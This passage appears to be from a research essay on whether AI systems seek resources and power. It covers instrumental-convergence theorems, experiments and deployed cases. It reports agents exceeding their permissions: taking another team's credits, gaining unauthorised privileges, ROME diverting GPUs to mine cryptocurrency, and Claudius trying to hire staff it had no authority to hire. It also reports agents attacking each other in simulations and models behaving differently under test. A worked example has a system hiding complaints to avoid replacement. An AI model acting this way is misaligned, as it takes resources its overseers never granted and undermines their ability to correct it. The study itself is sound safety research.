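Suppose some plan using extra resources from a region does better than the best plan without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region, because a strategy that leaves the region alone can do no better than the best plan without those resources.

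A mild preference for leaving the region alone does not change this. If the most that events in the region can matter to the agent is Δ, the result still holds as long as

value with the resources > value without them + Δ.

For example, suppose the best plan is worth 13 with the resources and 10 without them. The theorem guarantees that the agent takes them if Δ is 2, but not if Δ is 4.

The theorem shows that the agent would take something, but not how much. To work out an amount, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit for one unit of energy, which destroys the bit, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose each region has 100 bits, the agent is indifferent to one region, and the other regions together contain at least 100 zeros. Every optimal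 strategy then burns at least 99 of the 100 bits in the region it is indifferent to. If people lived there, they would lose nearly everything, even though the agent wasn't hostile to them.

The agent burns so many bits because there is always another 0 to change. If the other regions contained only three 0s, burning three bits would complete the goal, and burning a fourth would achieve nothing.

The model also makes acquisition unusually easy. Since only the final state counts, the agent loses nothing by waiting, unlike the agent fetching the milk. It knows exactly what each action will do, so its attempts never fail. Other agents appear only as part of a region whose response the agent can already predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that practical systems would have to rely on approximations, and that their results may have little bearing on which strategies such systems could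 find. Their theorem shows that an agent's indifference to people does not protect them if the agent could benefit from the resources they use, but it does so by assuming, in effect, that step 5 of the argument is true.

### The cost and the risk of failure

Step 5 can be written as a condition. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt to get some resource succeeds and *G* the gain to the agent's goal if it does. Let *C* be the cost of trying, *q* the probability that the attempt goes badly wrong, and *L* the loss to the goal in that case. Trying is worthwhile when

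*p* · *G* > *C* + *q* · *L*,

that is, when the expected gain exceeds the cost plus the expected loss from failure. Every quantity is measured by the agent's own goal and compared with what would happen if it did not try.

Suppose that the second compressor would prevent 20 spoilage reports over the next four years, and that the manager would agree to buy it with a probability of 90%. Writing the request takes time that the system could have spent discouraging a complaint, so trying costs one report. If the worst that can happen is a polite refusal, the system expects to gain

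0.9 × 20 = 18 reports

for a cost of one, and it should ask.

Now add a 2% chance that the request makes the manager suspicious. He looks through the system's old messages, notices that it has been discouraging complaints, and replaces it with one that passes them all on. That would mean 1,000 more reports over the same four years, so the expected loss is

0.02 × 1,000 = 20 reports.

The total on the right is now 21, which is more than 18, so the system should not ask. A 2% chance of disaster has reversed the choice, although the compressor is as useful as before and the manager is just as likely to agree. The break-even risk is 1.7%.

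An agent also has little reason to be cautious if it expects to lose nearly everything even without trying. If the manager already plans to replace the system next month, being found out would bring the replacement forward by only a few weeks. The loss might then be about 20 reports instead of 1,000, and the expected loss would fall to 0.4 reports.

Costs and risks also weaken the figure of three in four from the earlier example. Let the four values be random numbers between 0 and 1, and charge the agent a fixed cost *c* for the second choice. The probability that the second choice is still better works out as

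¾ − *c* + *c*⁴/4,

which drops to about one half when *c* is a quarter. If there is instead a probability *r* that the second choice leaves the agent with nothing, the figure becomes ¾ · (1 − *r*), and a risk of one third brings it down to one half. Even with random goals, therefore, a moderate cost is enough to remove the tendency.

Some people answer that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that what counts as a drawback depends on what an agent wants, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. The objection holds for drawbacks such as delay, which matter for some goals and not others. It is less convincing for the risk of failure, because a more capable agent would usually fail less often whatever it wanted. Greater ability should therefore raise *p* and lower *q*, though by how much depends on who is trying to stop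 the agent.

### Goals that are easy to satisfy

With some goals, an agent has little to gain from acquiring more resources. Suppose the agent fetching milk doesn't mind how long it takes and already has a 99% chance of delivering the quart. No amount of money could raise that chance by more than one percentage point.

Tarsney describes a general form of this choice. An agent can stay in its present position, which is worth *v*, or accept a risk *r* of a bad outcome worth *b* for the chance of a more powerful position worth *w*. It should take the gamble if

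(1 − *r*) · *w* + *r* · *b* > *v*, which means *r* < (*w* − *v*)/(*w* − *b*).

If the powerful position guarantees complete success (*w* = 1) and the bad outcome is complete failure (*b* = 0), the greatest acceptable risk is 1 − *v*. The milk agent would accept a risk of up to 1%, while an agent with a 20% chance of reaching its goal by ordinary means would accept up to 80%. Ambitious goals are therefore more worrying than modest ones, even if both are equally far from what people intended.

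Even an agent with a modest goal has some reason to acquire resources. If its goal is to have a quart of milk and it could get a spare without any risk or cost, it would have a slight reason to do so, since the first might spill. One proposal is to build agents that accept any plan that is good enough rather than seek the best, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe by itself, because one good enough plan might be to build a second agent that does maximise. A satisficer would have no reason to prefer that plan to going to the shop, but its goal doesn't rule the plan out.

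### Trade or taking

An agent can often get resources by trading with people. The AI writers J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser have argued that trade and cooperation are useful for a wide range of goals, so intelligent systems would tend to behave ethically. The model of regions supports this only in part because, according to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than taking would.

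Suppose that trading with some group brings in 10 units a year for 20 years, or 200 in total, and that the agent doesn't mind waiting. If it could seize 150 units at once but would lose the trade, it should keep trading. If it could seize 300, it should take them, provided that it was certain to succeed. With a 40% chance of failing and ending up with nothing, taking is worth

0.6 × 300 = 180,

and trade is better again. People can therefore influence the choice by offering good terms of trade and by making theft likely to fail. But the first of these loses its force if the agent becomes able to produce for itself whatever it used to buy.

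Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a very powerful agent wouldn't necessarily leave people alone just because space contains much more matter and energy than the Earth does, since it could take both. However much there is elsewhere, the agent has reason to take the Earth's resources if they yield more than it would use up in collecting them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that living matter on an average square metre stores about 10⁸ joules, or ten days' worth of sunlight. They think it would be hard to argue that collecting this energy uses more than it yields, given how easily humans do it. This is a good reply, but farmers and foresters don't usually have to overcome the resistance of an entire species, and the agent would have to count the resources needed to do that.

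### Advantages that serve every goal

Tarsney wrote partly in answer to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, and asked how much of the convergence thesis holds under very few assumptions. His agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. At any point, it can choose among lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes. Tarsney counts a position as more powerful if it makes a wider range of lotteries available, and he examines several meanings of "wider".

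The most demanding one gives the strongest result. Suppose that there are three outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can pick one outcome and give it a probability of 50%, with 25% for each of the others. In a strong position, it can give its favourite 80%, with 10% for each of the others. If the agent values the outcomes at *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, of which *u*₁ is the highest, the strong position is better by

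0.3 · *u*₁ − 0.15 · (*u*₂ + *u*₃).

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the agent values all three outcomes equally. Every agent that cares which outcome occurs prefers the strong position, and would accept at least a very small risk to reach it. This result holds even when the goal is fixed on any one outcome, unlike the figure of three in four. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power could improve an agent's position in this way, but admits that this requires "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

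Without such an all-round improvement, the prediction often depends on the goal. Tarsney shows this by comparing two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to one half and leaves the others at one sixth each.

| Agent | Value of striking out one outcome | Value of favouring one outcome |
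|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that would be satisfied with every outcome but one mainly wants protection against that outcome, while an agent that would be satisfied with only one outcome wants help reaching it. Tarsney uses this case to prove that no ranking of all possible positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would tend to choose.

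He adds that the thesis becomes more predictive as an agent gets closer to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For every goal, having absolute power is at least as good as being in any other position. Most agents with a fair chance of gaining it would be tempted to try, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have many rivals and seeking power is very risky, the thesis might be of little use for predicting how an agent would behave.

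Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are even roughly random. An agent might also dislike seeking power. Gallow, for example, imagines an agent that would rather keep calculating the digits of π than stop to take over the world. Tarsney thinks that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. But developers do know something about their systems, and they could try to train them to dislike seeking power.

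One agent's power, in his sense, also need not reduce anyone else's. If four friends order a pizza and each would happily accept any topping the others suggested, all four have absolute power over the pizza. An agent has a reason to take power away from others only when they want something different from what it wants and would not accept its choice.

Thorstad stresses that these arguments are far from showing that AI would cause a catastrophe. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that AI systems would disempower humanity has to show that they would want that much power and would accept the harm of getting it. The theorem about regions partly supports this for an agent that is indifferent to people and has a goal with no natural stopping point, but it does not show that training would produce such an agent.

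All these results concern reasons to want resources. None estimates the chance of getting them, so the value of *p* in the cost condition has to come from facts about locks, budgets, laws, rivals and the agent's own abilities.

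## Controlled experiments: whether AI systems seek and obtain resources

The theorems about convergence describe when an agent would have reason to gather resources, but only experiments can show whether present AI systems act on such reasons and whether they succeed. Some experiments test whether a model seeks resources by giving it a task it can do honestly and watching whether it takes more than the task needs or the rules allow. Others test its ability by telling it to make money or obtain computing power and measuring how far it gets. A model that earns money when told to may never do so unasked, so success on a test of ability is not evidence about whether the model seeks resources on its own.

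### What models write about instrumental goals

In 2025, He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written tasks, to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, so it is plausibly where models would pick up such goals, if they do at all. The tasks cover six behaviours: evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people. None of these is itself resource gathering, although extra copies of a model would need computing power.

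Comparing a model that had this training with one that didn't can mislead, because two models usually differ in other ways too. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided this problem in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning.

| Stage of training | Answers flagged (of 76) | Rate |
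|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 35 | 46.1% |
| After all the reinforcement learning | 9 | 11.8% |

The behaviour was nearly twice as common at step 200 as at the first stage, but in the finished model it was less than half as common as at the first stage, so the training's apparent effect depends on which step is measured. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Extra resources are of little use there, so the result may not carry over to models that developers train on long tasks with budgets.

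The peak is also uncertain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's answers but on only 55% at step 200. Alparslan and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that, so some later versions may have been cut off before they reached a plan. Above all, InstrumentalEval records what a model writes, and a model can describe a plan it would never carry out.

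### Agents that compete for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents on a simulated grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gains 50 from each energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can share energy, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill another agent and take its energy. In most of the experiments, the agents have no assigned goal.

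When energy was plentiful, most GPT-4o mini agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, but a minority built up much larger reserves first. GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down once they had plenty, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. Masumori and Ikegami also tried telling the agent, in one sentence added to the prompt, that it was a player in a simulation game.

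| Model | Attacks with the standard prompt | Attacks with the game sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

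Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that the attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when it believed it was playing. A simpler explanation is that the prompt invited the attacks. It told the agents they could kill others for their energy, gave them nothing else to pursue, and asked them to describe their thoughts and feelings. A model trained on many stories about starving castaways could treat the prompt as another such story and continue it without wanting to survive. If so, one more sentence about the setting could easily change how the model continues the story.

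They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. When told to fetch a treasure from behind a lethal strip of poison, both obeyed in every trial. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third when it crossed the poison.

A successor study, *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows how much such behaviour depends on the values in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents who worked in three factories. The factories could produce at most 25 units a day in total, and the agents needed about 25 to stay alive, so there was never quite enough for everyone. Agents could give, cooperate or attack. They were prompted in ways that strengthened or weakened one value at a time, such as benevolence or power.

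Prompts that emphasised power correlated with more betrayal and more deception (0.87 for each, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Prompts that played power down correlated with less of both (−0.87 and −0.97). Communities without benevolence soon collapsed. If scarcity alone made agents take from others whatever their values, changing those values should have mattered less than this. But power and benevolence both concern how agents treat other people and their belongings. A fairer test of convergence would give agents goals unrelated to either, such as writing poems or cataloguing stars, and compare how much agents with different goals took from others.

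### Unauthorised shortcuts at work

Two studies from 2026 addressed the question more directly by giving models ordinary office work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Three of the shortcuts involved resources. An agent could take cloud-service credits from another team's budget, run a job on graphics processors (GPUs) under a higher-priority account, or draw on a restricted reserve to make an audit pass. The prompts did not mention the shortcuts, but the agents could discover them from the files and tools.

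Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried each version three times, for a total of 1,680 attempts. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%).

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, with a vague rule | 14 | 6.7% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
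| The same, with critical stakes and talk of survival | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the first and last counts directly, and the others can be calculated from the differences between versions and the total. The rules allowed the shortcut in 18 of the 86 cases, so the rate of disobedience was lower than 5.1%.

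The agents mostly took shortcuts when they needed them. Emphasising the stakes had almost no effect, but blocking the official procedure raised the rate of shortcuts ninefold. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the recorded steps and found 83 cases in which a shortcut served the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first. In one blocked task, cutting back services left a team 500 credits short. The model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team without the required approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took exactly what the task needed, which is consistent with a limited goal, since an agent that wanted resources in general would have had a reason to take more.

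Models differed greatly. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 attempts each. With that many attempts, the true rate for either model could still be nearly 2%.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a simulated Linux computer. Each model was given 40 long sessions of ten maintenance tasks, for 2,800 tasks in all. Power-seeking was defined as any attempt to gain resources, privileges or protection from shutdown beyond what a task required. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers upheld 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. The rate per model ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before any correction, the judge found unnecessary gathering of resources in an average of 0.87% of tasks, with GPT-5 mini highest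 at 3.7%.

Some of these cases had little to do with power. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes started on the next one without instructions, having guessed what it involved. The judge may also have missed cases. Azarm and colleagues checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed, found nothing, and assumed that the rest were harmless. If one in a hundred of those 2,749 tasks was a missed case, the total would rise from 40 to 67. The judge did flag all 40 sessions in which the prompt openly told a model to seek power, but those were easy to recognise.

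Even a rate of 1.4% can matter in heavy use. If every task carried the same independent risk, an agent that did 100 tasks would seek power at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%.

Both studies also found these low rates in short jobs. Hoarding is useful over weeks or months, but an agent whose work ends after ten tasks has little use for a reserve. Even a perfectly calculating agent might therefore have left the extra resources alone.

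### Prompts, role-play and awareness of the test

The largest attempt to find out what triggers such behaviour is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers collected 628,653 responses from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. They looked for acts that people would disapprove of, few of which concerned resources. In one workplace, an employee asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase of GPUs, and the model could misbehave by not sending it.

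Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of the scenarios independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent that pursues a goal. One of these was whether the agent's goal conflicted with the company's. The other six included the date when the story was set and instructions about how autonomously to act. The researchers then fitted a formula in which each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by some factor.

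The two groups of features explained about equal shares of the behaviour. Stating a goal or adding a conflict had the expected effect in 92% of the cases where the effect was large, so the models' behaviour depended partly on goals. But whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. That counts against the instrumental explanation, because an agent that wants a result has no reason to break rules when doing so won't help achieve it.

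The office tasks produced a different result on this point, with agents using a permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. The two results would be consistent if models respond more to usefulness when it is obvious from their tools than when it is a background detail. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they described usefulness more subtly than the conflicts and threats.

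The first versions of their scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they adjusted the scenarios until models misbehaved. This makes role-play more likely, since a scenario tuned to produce misconduct may read like a story that calls for it. Pressure can have a similar effect. *PropensityBench* (2025) puts models under pressure from scarce resources, short deadlines and urgent missions, and offers them a safe tool and a dangerous one that both do the job. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models often chose the dangerous tool in those tests but seldom took shortcuts in the team's own, calmer tasks.

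Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In the AISI scenarios, the Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they were probably in a test. In the office tasks, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks like this in only 11 of the 1,680 records, and in ten of those the agent took no shortcut. However, a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. A model that recognizes a safety test might behave better than usual, while one that thinks it is in a drama might play the villain. The survival simulations therefore probably overstate how much their models would misbehave in ordinary use, and the office tests may understate it.

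### Simulated businesses and paid work

Tests of ability tell the model to make money, so they don't measure whether it would seek money on its own. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine, which involves acquiring capital and managing resources. Each part of the job is very simple, but the job is difficult because it lasts so long. Runs exceed 20 million tokens, according to *The Agent Board* (2026), and agents' performance often deteriorated along the way. The test therefore exposed a weakness in keeping a simple business going, not in understanding how one works.

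Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year, and in a version called the Arena, several agents compete, each running one machine. *AutoVend* (2026) lists similar tests with a supermarket, a single online store and up to four stores that share a warehouse. It also points out that an agent's final result shows little about why it succeeded or failed. Two agents could end the year with the same balance, one after steady trade and the other after a good spring and a disastrous autumn, and only the first would be likely to do well the next year.

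A profit in a simulation is also only partial evidence that an agent could acquire resources by itself, because the experimenters supply the machine and the right to trade. An AI system acting alone would first have to obtain a place to sell, goods and a way to receive payment. Remote work needs no premises or stock, so it is a more natural source of income for a system that runs on a server. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure how much of this work AI can automate. To earn a living from the work, however, someone also has to find clients, agree prices, deal with complaints and collect the money.

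### Tests of component skills

AISI has tested AI models on skills that a system would need to operate without its developers' support, including obtaining money and computing power. Success in these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute still judged that models at that time would be unlikely to succeed in the real world.

These two findings are compatible. One model could average 60% by succeeding at each of ten skills six times out of ten, and another by always succeeding at six of the skills and always failing at the other four. If operating independently takes all ten skills, the second model will always fail. The first would get through all ten in one attempt with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

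### Ten steps in a row

Suppose that the system at the dairy's cold store decides to earn the price of a second compressor by translating documents. It has to find a client, agree a price, do the work, get paid, order the machine and so on, through ten steps in all. If each step succeeds with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds with a probability of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

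The system would need to get each step right about 99% of the time to succeed 90% of the time overall. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) likewise notes that small errors can compound over an agent's many steps.

The same arithmetic applies to the length of a job. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in the time a human expert would take, before a model's success falls to a given rate. Suppose that a model succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, and that it is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work. It would then succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about 36 minutes. On a 40-hour project, it would succeed with a probability of

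(½)^(40/4) ≈ 0.1%.

Assuming that steps are independent is often too pessimistic, because an agent that is good at one step tends to be good at the next. If half of all agents never fail and the other half succeed at each step 80% of the time, the average success rate per step is still 90%, but the average chance of completing ten steps rises to 55%.

Retries help much more. If the system can retry a failed step once with the same chance of success, it fails at that step only when both attempts fail.

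| Attempts allowed at each step | Success at one step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% |

A single retry therefore makes an unlikely plan likely to succeed, as long as the system notices the failure and can still fix it. If half of all failures are final, as when a client leaves or the dairy switches the system off, even unlimited retries raise the chance of completing the plan to only 58%. Retries also don't help against an obstacle that never changes, such as a bank that opens accounts only for people.

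An agent that learns can do better because it can change its approach. In Chandra and colleagues' mechanical puzzles, trials helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more when it also had notes on what had worked before. Copies of a model can share such notes, so one copy's failure could spare the others the same mistake. But the people the agent deals with learn too. A client who has paid for one bad translation will check the next one more carefully, and a bank that has caught one false application will examine the rest more closely.

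## Deployed systems: what AI agents have obtained outside the laboratory

In tests of business ability, the experimenters supply a simulated market without real money. Since 2025, AI agents have also run real shops and hired real workers, and in at least two cases they have used computers without permission. Useful points of comparison between these cases are the system's goal, the resource it gained, who supplied the resource, whether anyone had authorised this, and how the case ended.

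| Case | Goal | Resource gained | Supplier | Authorised? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop at Anthropic, 2025 | Run a small shop at a profit | Stock, income, people to fill the shelves | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Yes | Early losses, later mostly profitable weeks |
| Shop in San Francisco, 2026 | Open a shop and make a profit | $100,000, premises, staff | Andon Labs | Yes | Still losing money in September 2026 |
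| Agents hiring through RentAHuman, 2026 | Whatever the agent's user wants done | Short physical jobs | People who sign up | Yes | Many volunteers, little confirmed work |
| ROME, a model in training, reported in 2025 | Complete programming tasks | Computing capacity for mining cryptocurrency | Its developers, unknowingly | No | Firewall alerts exposed it |
| OpenAI agents under test, July 2026 | Solve security exercises | Internet access, logins, other companies' servers | Nobody knowingly | No | OpenAI shut the agents down |

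### A shop in an office

In early 2025 Anthropic let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, a trial it called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the office messaging system. Anthropic described the business as a preliminary test of an AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources".

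Claudius got physical help by emailing Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, whose employees came to fill the shelves. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, although nobody told Claudius this. The emails could not reach anyone outside the experiment, so Claudius had access to the physical world only through a few people who had agreed in advance to help.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would bear the request in mind. Claudius also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that did not exist, and let customers talk it into discounts. After a customer pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

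The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models received a web browser, records of what each item had cost, and instructions to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks the research procedure helped more than appointing a second agent as chief executive. That agent approved nearly nine in ten of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and refused over 100.

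Claudius still couldn't spend money by itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check each purchase and gave it no means of payment. People also delivered the goods and rescued the agents from bad deals. Claudius once tried to obtain labour that nobody had offered. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when another employee said it had no authority to hire anyone.

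Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which left them behaving more like a friend than a trader. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* exploited this weakness when Anthropic lent them the system, and talked it into giving away its entire stock. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's own agents at that time had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in to help.

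### Shops and cafés with AI managers

In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. The company had already signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, at $7,500 a month according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was told to open a shop and make a profit. Luna named and designed the shop, Andon Market, stocked it with books, candles and games, and watches the premises through security cameras.

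Luna had no robot, but it got a good deal of physical work done by hiring people. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, it found decorators online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It also interviewed job applicants, without always telling them that it was an AI, and applied for credit. The credit application was an attempt to add to the money that Andon Labs had provided, though it also served the goal that the company had set.

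Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and formally employs the staff, all of which required legal standing. Fortune (2026) describes a similar arrangement for hiring at an Andon Labs café, where the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. An AI agent can evidently do much of the work of recruiting, but these cases don't show that it could do so without a company to act as the employer.

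The shop has not made a profit. The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) put its losses at $13,000 in April, when it was paying its three workers $22 to $24 an hour. According to a reporter at the news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Luna had about $60,000 left by September, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model.

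The true loss is probably larger than the missing $40,000. Five months' rent comes to

5 × $7,500 = $37,500.

Andon Labs presumably pays some of Luna's bills separately. If Luna's budget had paid the rent, only $2,500 of the fall in that budget would be left to cover wages, decoration, stock and the AI model. Sales would have had to pay for nearly all the rest, but they were far below the cost of the model alone. Andon Labs also has a reason to keep an unprofitable shop open, because it wants to learn what AI managers can do, whereas an ordinary landlord or lender would eventually stop supporting it.

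Accounts differ on how much of the work Luna does. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. The SFGate reporter wrote that people have to approve every decision. One of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that he almost felt he was running the shop alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager.

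The shop's first dismissal suggests that Luna needs prompting as well as approval. A worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had responded with warnings and extra training, having lost track of an attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Stan reports that an Andon Labs founder thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

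These businesses also show that an agent with general knowledge can make mistakes because it lacks a simple fact about the place. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison quotes Andon Labs on Mona, the agent that runs its café in Sweden. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. In San Francisco, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk could see the mistake at a glance. He also sometimes ignores requests to check the back room, because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

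### Paying people for single tasks

AI agents can hire people for physical tasks through the marketplace RentAHuman, without needing a lease or permanent staff. People list their skills and location, and an agent picks someone and pays when the job is done. The Decoder reports that payment is in stablecoins, digital money designed to keep a steady value against an ordinary currency. An agent can hold stablecoins without a bank account, but it still has to obtain them.

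RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people, has had no trouble attracting willing workers. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that it opened on 1 February 2026 and that registrations later approached 600,000. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, counted only 70 AI agents when the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, or about one agent per thousand people. Researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, so the number of available workers is uncertain.

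One job on RentAHuman offered $40 for picking up a parcel. It drew 30 applicants but remained undone, so neither the price nor a lack of volunteers explains the failure. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. Both accounts come from the site's early period. The company now says on its page at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that it collects data for robotics firms and is helping with an AI-managed laundromat. These claims don't show how often an agent, rather than its human owner, decides what to buy.

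### A model in training that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports a case in which, unlike those so far, nobody wanted the agent to have the resources it obtained. The agent was ROME, a language model that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained to carry out long programming tasks. During reinforcement learning, ROME practised by running code on the team's servers and received rewards for completing tasks.

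One morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from those servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital coins by doing large amounts of computation. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals in different training runs, so the team compared when the violations occurred with records of what the model was doing, and found that they coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. The team concluded that the model had diverted graphics processors to mining and, in another incident, had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The tasks neither requested nor required either action.

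Matching the times was a sensible check, and the repeated violations make a single unlucky accident less likely. But outsiders have little to examine, because the published account omits how much the model mined, how long this lasted and who would have received the coins. According to the account, the model started the steps that led to the traffic, but that would also be true if it had unknowingly run a program with mining software hidden in it.

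The paper calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training. That label needs more support, because a model has no obvious way to use cryptocurrency to pass a programming test. The model might have learned to pursue money for its own sake, like the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. It might also have imitated mining scripts in its training data without any further purpose. ROME's behaviour is evidence that training can produce unauthorised use of resources, but only weak evidence that the model acquired the resources as a means to its goal.

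In response, the team collected the records of unsafe behaviour and built training examples in which the model meets a similar risk and avoids it. All the computing capacity that ROME misused was already available to it for training, so it did not have to acquire any.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

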